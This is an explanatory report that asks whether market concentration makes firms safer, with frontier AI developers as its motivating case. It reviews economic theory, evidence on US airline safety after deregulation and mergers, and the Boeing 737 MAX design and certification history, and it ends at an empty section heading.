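# Does Market Concentration Make Firms Safer? Evidence from Other Industries and the Case of Frontier AI

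## How market concentration could raise or lower safety

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, a duopoly of equal firms 5,000, and a market of ten equal firms 1,000. Competition authorities use the index to review mergers, mostly because they worry about prices. The link between concentration and safety is less settled. Economists have looked for one in airlines, cars, drugs, hospitals, nuclear power and banking. They have measured safety either by investment (the money, staff and time a firm devotes to making harm less likely or less severe) or by outcomes such as accidents, recalls or deaths.

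The question has returned because of frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some people argue that the world would be safer with fewer of them, and this report tests that claim. They argue that each developer fears a rival will release first, which tempts it to shorten testing and skip precautions. With fewer rivals, the temptation would be weaker, and a single developer, or two or three that trust one another, could take the time needed for safety.

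The claim that market concentration affects safety is plausible, but people who make it usually combine five things: the number of firms, the intensity of competition, firm size, profit margins and races. The intensity of competition is how readily buyers switch when a rival makes a better offer. Two airlines that fly the same route at the same hour may compete harder than ten restaurants with different menus. Firm size means output and assets, and in a growing market firms can become both more numerous and larger. The profit margin is the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, as a share of the price. It tends to be high where buyers have few alternatives, but a patent or a regulator can also keep it high. A race is rivalry in which most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, as when two laboratories seek the same patent.

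The HHI measures only market shares. Four firms with 25% each give an HHI of 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 5,200, but the index doesn't measure how hard the firms compete or whether they are racing. A merger that cuts the number of firms from five to four very probably changes firm size, usually raises margins, and may leave a race unchanged. It therefore matters whether a theory of safety depends on market shares, the number of firms, firm size, margins, or racing.

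### A baseline in which market structure makes no difference

In the textbook baseline model, concentration has no effect on safety. Suppose a firm that takes care x spends c(x) to make each unit, and each unit causes expected harm h(x) to its buyer. More care raises c and lowers h. Under strict liability, the firm must compensate every injured buyer, so its full cost per unit is c(x) + h(x). If the firm owes no compensation, buyers who know the risk will pay h(x) less for each unit, so the firm loses the same amount in revenue. Either way, the firm does best by choosing the level of care that minimises c(x) + h(x), which is also the best level for society.

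That calculation does not depend on the number of firms. If a better brake costs $40 per car and prevents $60 of expected injury, a monopolist will fit it and so will each of twenty competitors. The monopolist sells too few cars at too high a price, but the cars are equally safe. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) notes that if no other factors mattered, competition authorities could ignore safety and courts in injury cases could ignore competition.

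This result holds only if several assumptions are all true. Buyers must know how safe each product is and all value safety equally. The costs of safety and the harm must both grow in proportion to the number of units sold. Nobody except the buyer can get hurt. Most of the economics of market structure and safety consists of dropping one of these assumptions and seeing which way the result changes.

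### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

The first assumption, that all buyers value safety alike, matters because a monopolist who charges everyone the same price sets it by the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. The monopolist gains from improving quality if the improvement raises what that buyer will pay by more than it costs per unit, but society's gain depends on what the improvement is worth to the average buyer. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traced the problem to the fact that prices don't reveal how much the other buyers, who would have bought anyway, value quality.

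An example shows that the error can go in either direction. Three people value a machine at $100, $80 and $60, and the machine is assumed to cost nothing to make. The monopolist earns the most by charging $60 and selling to all three. A guard then becomes available at $15 per machine.

- If the three buyers value the guard at $30, $20 and $10, it is worth $60 in total and costs $45, so it ought to be there. But the marginal buyer will pay only $10 more, and the monopolist leaves it off.
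- If they value it at $5, $10 and $20, it is worth $35 in total and still costs $45. The marginal buyer will pay $20 more, and the monopolist fits it anyway.

A monopolist may supply too little safety or too much, depending on whether the buyers who care most about safety also value the product most. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, studied a realistic case in which heavy users of a dangerous product benefit most from it but also have the most accidents. If their extra benefit outweighs the harm from their extra accidents, they are the firm's most committed customers. The marginal buyer is then a light user who seldom gets hurt, so the firm disclaims liability and under-invests in safety. If the extra harm outweighs the extra benefit, the marginal buyer is a heavy user, and the firm accepts liability by contract and invests efficiently.

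Spence analysed a monopolist, but most markets have several sellers both before and after a merger, so his result does not settle how a merger affects quality. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) extends the analysis to oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. There a firm also considers the customers it could take from rivals, and whether a lower price or a better product would take more of them. Suppose a price cut brings in 100 customers, 60 of them from rivals, while a quality improvement also brings in 100, but only 30 from rivals. Firms then rely more on price to compete and supply too little quality, even when all buyers value quality equally, a case in which a monopolist would supply the right amount. In Gaudin's model, this comparison and Spence's gap between marginal and average buyers together determine whether a merger raises or lowers quality. The effect can go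 either way, so predicting it requires measuring how buyers in the particular market respond.

### How much of its revenue a firm spends on quality

Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner derived a condition in 1954 that combines these opposing effects in one fraction. They were mainly interested in advertising, but the same logic applies to any spending that attracts buyers, including spending on safety that buyers notice.

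Let a firm sell q units at price p, with a cost of m for each extra unit, and let it spend s on quality. Its profit is (p − m)q − s. It should keep adding to s until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of extra margin. Written as a share of revenue, that gives

s / pq = [(p − m) / p] × (quality elasticity of demand),

where the quality elasticity is the percentage rise in sales that follows from a 1% rise in quality spending. A firm that also sets its own price will choose a margin, (p − m)/p, equal to one divided by the price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in sales that follows from a 1% rise in price. Putting the two together:

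share of revenue spent on quality = quality elasticity / price elasticity.

More competition normally raises both elasticities, because buyers with alternatives react more strongly to changes in price and quality. The share spent on quality can therefore fall or rise. The table gives illustrative values.

| Situation | Quality elasticity | Price elasticity | Margin | Share spent on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
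| Little competition | 0.2 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| More competition, felt mainly in price | 0.3 | 4 | 25% | 7.5% |
| More competition, felt strongly in quality | 0.6 | 4 | 25% | 15% |
| More competition, regulator holds the margin at 50% | 0.3 | no role | 50% | 15% |

In the second row, buyers care more about quality than before, but the firm spends a smaller share of its revenue on it because each customer it wins brings in half the margin. In the third row, buyers respond three times as strongly to quality while the margin has only halved, so spending rises.

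Only the last row gives a clear prediction. When a regulator fixes the price above the cost of one more unit, firms cannot compete on price and competition cannot erode the margin. More competition can then only raise the quality elasticity, so quality goes up. If the regulator sets the price below that cost, every extra customer loses the firm money and the prediction reverses. Researchers usually test this prediction on hospitals that receive a fixed fee per patient.

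All four rows give spending as a share of revenue, so a firm that loses half its sales to entrants may spend a larger share but a smaller total. The quality elasticity also reflects only what buyers can see. Safety that buyers don't notice before they purchase has an elasticity near zero, so the condition predicts almost no spending on it under any market structure unless courts, regulators or the firm's reputation give the firm another reason to spend.

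### Safety that a firm pays for once

The baseline also assumed that safety costs a set amount per unit, but much of the cost is the same however many units a firm sells. A car maker designs an airbag before it sells the first car that has one, and a drug company runs its trials before it sells the first pill. Larger firms can spread these costs over more units, which gives them an advantage. Suppose a design change costs $1 million and prevents $3 of harm per unit. A firm that sells 500,000 units gains $1.5 million and makes the change. If five firms split the same market equally, each would gain only $300,000, so none would make the change.

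In Daughety and Reinganum's model of this situation, firms first choose how much to invest in safety, then see one another's choices, and then decide how much to produce. Adding firms lowers the safety of each firm's product because each firm spreads its investment over fewer units, as in the airbag example.

The same model has a second measure of competition, how closely buyers regard the products as substitutes, and it affects safety differently. As products become closer substitutes, safety at first falls, because each firm's product is worth less to buyers who already have something like it. Past a certain point, safety rises. The firm with the safer product has a lower full cost per unit, including expected harm, so it expands while its rivals cut back, and with close substitutes this gain outweighs the first effect. With more than two firms and close enough substitutes, firms may even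 spend more on safety than a social planner would want, because taking a customer from a rival benefits the firm but not society. More competition can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on which measure is used.

*Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) uses a simpler model in which a firm's safety is proportional to its own output. A merger therefore raises output per firm and safety, but lowers total output. To illustrate, we can assume a demand intercept of 10, a demand slope of 1.5, a harm of 5 per accident, a safety-cost parameter of 50 and buyers who judge the risk correctly. Going from five firms to two then roughly doubles each firm's safety level, from 0.06 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 would mean no accidents, and cuts total output by 15%. The paper's main finding is that strict liability gives firms a stronger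 motive to merge than no liability does when buyers underestimate a product's risk. If a researcher finds that concentrated markets are safer, strict liability may therefore have caused both the concentration and the safety.

The effect of concentration also depends on whether harm accumulates across products. Mercury from several kinds of fish, for example, builds up in the same body, and the danger grows faster than the total dose. In Daughety and Reinganum's analysis of such cases, splitting the market among more firms does not dilute the risk. If each firm also has fixed costs, society does best with a single firm, provided the state regulates its price or subsidises its output, because otherwise it will sell too little. Where each product causes a separate harm, as with different dishes at a buffet, more firms do spread the risk, although each of them takes less care.

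### Reputation and future profits

We have assumed so far that buyers know how safe a product is, but they often find out only after they buy it. A firm can then promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the money it saves. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep such a promise if no court could enforce it. To make conditions as favourable to honesty as they could, they assumed that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and never forgets, and that the firm cannot start again under another name.

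Even so, at the fully competitive price every firm cheats. Price there just covers the cost of high quality, so an honest firm earns nothing in the future and has nothing to lose. To keep firms honest the price must be high enough that the stream of future profits is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If honest profit per period is H, the cheating profit is C and the interest rate is r, the stream is worth H/r today and the cheat, who collects at the end of the period, gets C/(1 + r). The firm stays honest as long as

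C / H < (1 + r) / r.

At an interest rate of 5% the right-hand side is 21, so a firm resists a temptation worth up to 21 periods of honest profit, compared with only 5 periods at a rate of 25%. A firm that badly needs money now, or doubts it will exist in a few years, acts as if its interest rate were high.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that fewer firms would be safer, since fewer firms usually means higher margins. But the firm stays honest to protect its future profit, and concentration is only one source of that profit. In Klein and Leffler's account, investments that a firm could not recover if it left the market, such as specialised equipment or years of brand advertising, also keep it honest, because it loses their value when its customers leave. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that high-quality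 goods sell above cost to compensate sellers for what they spent building their reputations. A market with many reputable firms can therefore have healthy margins, while a duopoly in a price war may have none.

Size also helps because, as Klein and Leffler note, a large firm can get away with cheating for less time. When news travels imperfectly, buyers learn mostly from family and friends, who are more likely to have bought from the same firm if it is large.

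Racing looks bad in this framework, for a reason that has little to do with the number of racers. When the winner takes most of the reward, C is large because the gain from cutting a corner is the prize itself, and H is small because the runner-up's honest profits are close to zero. Going from six racers to two may raise each one's chance of winning, but it does not give a careful firm a steady income to protect. Economists have examined this more closely using formal models of AI races.

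Reputation also has limits that no market structure removes. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) pointed out that reputation rewards good quality only after a lag. If sellers fix their quality once and for all, buyers come to expect, and get, lower quality than they would if they were fully informed. The lag is longer when accidents are rare. A firm whose precautions fail once in thirty years on average can neglect them for a decade and still have a clean record. Reputation also depends on buyers being able to tell firms apart. Daughety and Reinganum discuss a model in which buyers know only the average safety of an industry's products. Each firm then pays for its own precautions but shares the credit with all its rivals, so without liability safety is too low. A merger would help in that case because the merged firm would keep more of the credit.

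### Reputation together with liability

Courts can fill part of the gap that reputation leaves, and competition may make them more or less necessary. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2017) modeled liability and reputation together in a market where firms sell differentiated products. They assumed that buyers also have to be careful, and that a buyer who is compensated for every loss has less reason to use the product properly. Their solution is partial liability, under which the firm pays for some of the harm and concern for its reputation provides the rest of the incentive to make the product safe.

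When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so the best level of liability rises to make up for it, consistent with the reputation argument. Adding competitors also reduces what a reputation is worth, but it changes how much a firm could gain by cutting back on safety, and that gain can rise or fall. The best level of liability may therefore rise over some range of firm numbers and fall over another. Chen and Hua conclude that the effect of competition depends on how one measures it, much as it did with safety that a firm pays for once.

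### Innovation

Safer products often come from research, so the dispute over competition and innovation also bears on safety. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power are better innovators because they have the money and can expect to keep the returns. Kenneth Arrow argued in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention that a monopolist has less motive to innovate than a newcomer, because its new product would partly replace profits it already earns. For example, a monopolist that earns $60 million a year and could earn $100 million with a new product gains $40 million a year from inventing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million.

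In *Competition and Innovation*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) reconciled the two with an inverted U, in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, and more competition strengthens that motive. Firms that are behind see less profit in catching up when competition is intense, so they give up. As competition increases, the second effect gradually outweighs the first.

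None of this was about safety specifically, so applying it to safety requires care. Research can make a product safer, or it can make it more powerful and introduce new hazards. If concentration slows innovation, it slows both kinds of research, and whether people end up safer depends on which kind the firms were doing.

### Harm to outsiders and firms that cannot pay

The mechanisms described so far work through buyers, or through courts acting for them. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as smoke from a factory or a bank failure that causes other banks to fail. In an earlier paper, *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum added such bystanders to their model. They explained that buyers who expect uncompensated losses pay less for the product, which reduces the firm's revenue, but bystanders can't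 put this pressure on the firm because they aren't paying for the product.

Harm to bystanders is a serious difficulty for the claim that concentration makes firms safer. A merger makes firms take account of harm they used to inflict on each other, such as a scandal that frightens customers away from the whole industry, but it gives them no such reason to take account of harm to bystanders. Concentration does reduce that harm indirectly, to the extent that a firm with market power sells less of the harmful product. It can also free up money for precautions, though higher profits don't give the owners a reason to spend that money on protecting bystanders.

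Liability to third parties could give a firm a reason to take precautions, but only up to the value of its assets. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, because it could not pay for that harm in full. Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so it would be worth society spending up to that much each year to remove the risk. But the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it would lose money by spending more than that on precautions.

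Size matters here too, and it favours concentration. If two such firms merge, the combined firm has $2 billion to lose and would bear a fifth of a $10 billion disaster instead of a tenth, as long as it does not move the dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. The improvement shrinks as the possible harm grows. In a $1 trillion disaster, the merged firm would bear 0.2% of the loss, compared with 0.1% for each separate firm.

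## Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares of US interstate airlines and decided which routes each could fly. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out those powers. New airlines entered, competition increased sharply, average fares fell and traffic grew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety, with authority over maintenance, crews and aircraft.

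People still had reasons to worry. While the Board controlled fares, airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed on service, as the theory of regulated prices predicts. After 1978, many passengers thought service had become worse. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) described the fear that safety, which passengers can't easily see, had declined at least as much. Advocates of a return to regulation argued that competition had reduced profits and that airlines were cutting corners to survive.

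### The accident record before and after 1978

Large US airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, though, so Rose also fitted a trend to the years 1955–1977 and compared later years with it. Later rates stayed close to the trend, and a regression on the data up to 1990 showed no significant jump at deregulation and no significant change of slope afterwards. Rates in the last four years, 1987–1990, were slightly above the trend, which she thought worth watching but too little to interpret.

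The causes of accidents don't suggest that airlines were skimping on maintenance either. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose summarises, sorted accidents by the event that set them off and found that the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than the rate for all accidents. Kennet examined the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between shop visits after deregulation, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

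New airlines may have been an exception to the improvement in safety after deregulation. Barnett and Higgins estimated that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new entrants. The figure for new entrants is based on only three fatal crashes, each at a different airline, and other researchers who compared early-1980s entrants with established airlines found no noticeable difference in safety.

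The accident rate could have kept falling even if deregulation harmed safety, because better aircraft and air traffic control were reducing accidents throughout. Without deregulation, the rate might have fallen faster. Nobody can check this, because no comparable group of US airlines stayed under the old rules.

Accident rates per flight also leave out deregulation's effect on road deaths. Driving is far more dangerous than flying, and cheap fares lead some people to fly instead of drive. McKenzie and Warner estimated that deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose found this implausibly high, since it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. But even a fifth of the estimated shift would have saved more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.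 A merger that raises fares would lead some travellers to drive instead, and any resulting road deaths would not appear in airline accident records.

### Profit and accidents

Airlines' accident records differed widely, so comparing airlines provides more evidence than a single national trend. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. She measured profitability by operating margin, or profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue.

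The average airline in her sample had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. For such small counts she used a Poisson model, in which

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors).

The other factors were average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights, and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. A separate term for each year controlled for any improvement that all airlines shared. Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents cost money and therefore affect the same year's margin.

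She estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. By this estimate, an airline whose margin is 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in her sample) would have 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, it would have 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if profit and accidents were unrelated, chance would produce a result this far from zero between 5% and 10% of the time.

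The relationship between profit and safety became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This helps to rule out the objection that competent managers make airlines both profitable and safe, while profit itself has no effect on safety. A lasting difference in management between airlines can't explain why the same airline has more accidents after a year of low profits.

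Rose then split the airlines by size. She also ran the model on incidents at 26 airlines in 1981–86. Incidents are hazardous events that don't cause death, serious injury or substantial damage, and they were roughly 30 times as common as accidents. The table uses her coefficients to show the change in accidents or incidents associated with an operating margin 5 percentage points higher, again comparing each airline with itself over time.

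| Size of airline | Change in accident rate | Change in reported incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −13% | −19% |
| Medium | −9% | −13% |
| Large | −3%, not distinguishable from zero | +4% |

Unlike the accident data, the incident data can exclude the possibility that the effect is the same for airlines of every size. But airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report. International flights in the sample had almost no reported incidents, and Rose suspected that airlines were leaving some out. She argued that underreporting probably makes the effect for smaller carriers look weaker than it is, since an airline in financial trouble would be more likely to hide incidents than to volunteer them.

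Rose suggested that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year and so don't have to cut safety spending. Either explanation would weaken the claim that mergers improve safety by raising profits. If higher profits are linked to better safety only at small and medium-sized airlines, a merger of two large ones could raise their margins without lowering their accident rates.

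Later work supports part of this. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reviews a study by Raghavan and Rhoades of 12 major and 18 regional US airlines in 1980–2002. It again linked higher profits to fewer accidents overall, but found no significant link among the majors. By contrast, a study by Dionne and colleagues of 120 Canadian airlines in 1976–87 found that small carriers with higher margins had more accidents, while those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. One possible explanation is that some small carriers raised their margins by cutting maintenance. The Canadian study also found worse safety at small airlines whose debts exceeded their assets, which fits the idea that firms close to failure take more risks.

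The relationship between profit and safety may also be nonlinear. Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, found that accident rates were highest at airlines close to their profit targets and lower at those far above or below. This is plausible if managers cut corners when a small saving would get them to the target, but see less reason to when they have already passed it or can't reach it. A modest rise in profit could then make a struggling airline less safe by bringing the target within reach.

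Rose warned that her results do not support a case for or against deregulation. Judging deregulation would also require knowing how much it changed profits and whether airlines had been providing too much or too little safety before. The same kind of information would be needed to draw a conclusion about concentration, which her model does not include.

### Concentration measured month by month

*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) relates the monthly number of accidents at US airlines to economic conditions and to the HHI of the domestic market. It covers 1,628 accidents between June 1990 and December 2014. The coefficient on the HHI was −2.855 (standard error 1.520). Taken literally, a 1% rise in the index from one month to the next goes with about 2.9% fewer accidents. The sign favours the view that concentration makes airlines safer, but like Rose's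 base estimate, the result is significant only at the 10% level. It reaches the 5% level in 15 of the 20 alternative versions of the model in the appendix, but all 20 use the same accidents and leave out the main model's adjustment for the number of accidents in the previous month.

The timing is a bigger problem than the significance level. Stamolampros compared the change in concentration with accidents in the same month. An airline that responds to weaker competition by hiring better mechanics or buying newer aircraft will see little benefit within weeks, and he allowed three months for fuel prices and interest rates to have an effect. Month-to-month changes in the HHI may also come mostly from seasonal schedules, and the model has no separate control for the time of year, even though storms and ice are seasonal too.

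His results on fuel prices are easier to interpret, because airlines don't control the price of fuel and an increase cuts their profits. A 10% rise was associated with 8–9% more accidents three months later. Higher fuel prices were also associated with more violations of workplace safety rules per inspection, which suggests that managers were cutting back on safety. However, the link with accidents appears only at the three-month delay, not at shorter ones.

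*Aviation Economics* (Sleiman, 2021), a dissertation, examined how many people were injured in each accident, using 850 US accident records from 1995 to 2018. More competition, measured as 10,000 minus the HHI, was associated with more injuries, with a coefficient of 1.727 (standard error 0.774), significant at the 5% level. But the implied effect is too large to believe, since a modest 147-point fall in the HHI would multiply the expected number of injuries by more than five. Most of the accidents injured few people or nobody, and only 19 destroyed the aircraft, so a few disasters could produce such a result. The model also leaves out how often accidents happen. If competition made accidents rarer but more severe, the model would capture only the increase in severity.

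Neither author observed a highly concentrated national market. Stamolampros's HHI ranged from 793 to 1,389, equivalent to about thirteen and seven equal-sized airlines respectively, and Sleiman's range was similar. But passengers choose among the few airlines that fly their route. For years, United and American were the only two rivals between Chicago O'Hare and Washington's Reagan National Airport, which a national index hardly reflects. We can therefore learn little from these estimates about what happens when an industry shrinks to two or three firms.

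### The record since the mergers

After 2005 the industry consolidated through a series of large mergers, including Delta with Northwest, United with Continental, and American with US Airways. Safety kept improving, and Sleiman cites a 2018 FAA figure that deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95% over two decades. Accidents fell both while deregulation was bringing in new airlines and while mergers were reducing the number of airlines, so the long-term trend supports neither side.

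A Colgan Air regional flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. No US passenger airline had another crash on that scale until 29 January 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. In November 2025 a UPS cargo jet lost an engine on take-off in Louisville and crashed, killing its three crew members and more than ten people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated both accidents. Two disasters in one year don't establish a new trend, and neither has an obvious connection to how many airlines there are. (The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 happened to foreign airlines and mainly concern the manufacturer.)

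### Why airlines seldom compete on safety

Mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they hardly ever mention safety in their advertising. Savage works through a model in which rival airlines would offer different levels of safety, and then explains why real airlines don't. In the model, if two airlines on a route are equally safe and alike in everything else, they can compete only on price, and their profits disappear. If one is safer and more expensive, each can keep the customers who prefer its combination of safety and price, and charge them more.

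Airlines prefer to compete on schedules, legroom and frequent-flier schemes, which passengers can easily compare, rather than on safety. The main reason is that passengers can't tell which mainstream airlines are safer. Crashes are too rare to rank airlines by, and when one happens it is often unclear whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. An airline that spent more on safety would have to charge more, and passengers would notice only the higher fare. Advertising a better crash record might also frighten people away from flying.

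Passengers react to a crash only briefly. Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated that a US airline loses demand equal to 10–15% of one month's traffic. In Taiwan the loss was about 22% a month for two and a half months, and rival airlines lost about 5% as well. Savage thinks passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline, which would explain why the industry hasn't sunk to the lowest level of safety it could get away with. Airlines get little reward for exceeding that level.

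This makes it hard to see how more competition would improve airline safety through customers' choices. It also limits the effect of reduced competition, because airlines that don't compete on safety have no rivalry over it to weaken. The remaining way reduced competition could improve safety is by raising profits, if airlines spend some of the increase on precautions.

### Punctuality is easier to study

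Economists know more about how competition affects delays. Large US airlines report their arrival times to the government, so a single busy route yields hundreds of observations a month. Punctuality also varies by route, so when two airlines merge, researchers can compare punctuality on the routes where they used to compete and on the routes where they didn't.

That comparison wouldn't work for safety even if crashes were common. As Savage points out, an airline chooses its level of safety for the whole network, because pilots, mechanics and aircraft move between routes. A carrier with a monopoly on one route and five rivals on another maintains its planes to the same standard for both.

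Mergers have had mixed effects even on service quality in general. According to Stamolampros, Chen and Gayle (2019) found that mergers reduced product quality in markets where the two airlines had competed directly. But Sleiman cites a study in which customers were more satisfied after United merged with Continental. Good service is also not a dependable sign of safety. Rhoades and Waguespack found that US regional airlines with more service complaints also had more safety incidents, but they found no such relationship among nine major airlines.

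### Profit, concentration or regulation

The case that profit makes airlines safer is the strongest of the three, though it applies mainly to small and medium-sized airlines and the Canadian results count against it. It also gives limited support to the claim that concentration improves safety, since a merger that made a weak regional carrier solvent might well make it safer. But a fall in fuel prices could do the same without changing the number of competitors, and the direct estimates for concentration are too fragile to show that it has an effect of its own.

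The effect of profits on safety is small compared with other differences in accident rates. Rose estimates that a profit margin 5 percentage points higher means about 5% fewer accidents, while the industry's accident rate fell by 54% from one decade to the next. Differences between countries are larger still. Barnett, whose figures Savage quotes, calculated that the risk of death per flight in 2000–2007 was about 1 in 14 million for airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 for those from the least developed group, and found no significant differences within each group. Regulators probably account for some of that gap, but rich countries also have better airports and lower risks of every kind, and the figures don't separate these causes.

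The US experience can't isolate the effect of safety regulation either, because the FAA kept its safety powers after deregulation in 1978. Accidents continued to decline as competition increased, but this doesn't show what airlines would have done without a safety regulator.

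## The Boeing 737 MAX and the market for large jets

Airlines buy nearly all their large jets from Boeing or Airbus. In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional staff, prosecutors and accident investigators gathered an unusually full record of how Boeing designed the plane and how the FAA approved it. People on both sides of the argument about concentration cite the case, some because they think competition with Airbus rushed Boeing, and others because they think Boeing faced too little competition to suffer for poor work.

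### How the market came down to two sellers

McDonnell Douglas was the third maker of large jets until 1997. When Boeing proposed to buy it, Boeing had about 60% of sales, Airbus was the only other significant rival, and new firms faced extremely high barriers to entry. The Federal Trade Commission still allowed the merger. Its staff had interviewed more than forty airlines, and almost all said that McDonnell Douglas no longer influenced the market. The company had invested too little for decades, and its models didn't share cockpits or engines, so airlines that bought several models saved little on training and spare parts. One commissioner, who would have pursued the case further, noted that the company had still won 4% of orders in 1996 and had a $7 billion backlog (Federal Trade Commission, 1997).

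European regulators were more worried. According to USINFO, a US government information service, they calculated that the merger would raise Boeing's share of the world market from 64% to 70%, and approved it only after Boeing made concessions. If Airbus held the other 30%, the HHI rose from about 5,030 to 5,800, a large increase in a market that was already very concentrated. But if the airlines were right about McDonnell Douglas, the merger barely reduced competition.

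Airlines can't switch quickly between the two remaining makers of large jets. At the end of October 2026 Boeing had 6,457 unfilled orders, according to AviationPros' *Boeing's Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year* (2026), and it had delivered 524 aircraft in the previous ten months. At that pace the backlog would last about ten years. Airbus also has a long backlog. An airline that changes supplier must retrain pilots and stock different parts as well. The two companies therefore compete much harder while an airline is choosing its next fleet than after it has signed.

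### From the A320neo to the grounding

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The fullest account of Boeing's response is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff were harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

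In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small jet for the end of the decade rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring the head of American Airlines reportedly phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. On 20 July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and committed to 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on 30 August, with commitments for 496 aircraft. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

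The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. A single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down even when the angle was normal.

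Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million on this contract alone, and nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

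The training goal affected the design and what Boeing told the FAA about it:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.
- In 2013 managers rejected a computer-based check on the airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.
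- The same year, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and more training.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Within hours it obtained the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the change.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had installed a second-hand sensor the day before, and its false readings led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included the design of MCAS and the lack of information for pilots, but also a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency.

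In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The aircraft did not return to US service until late 2020. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's response.

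### Certification by the company's own employees

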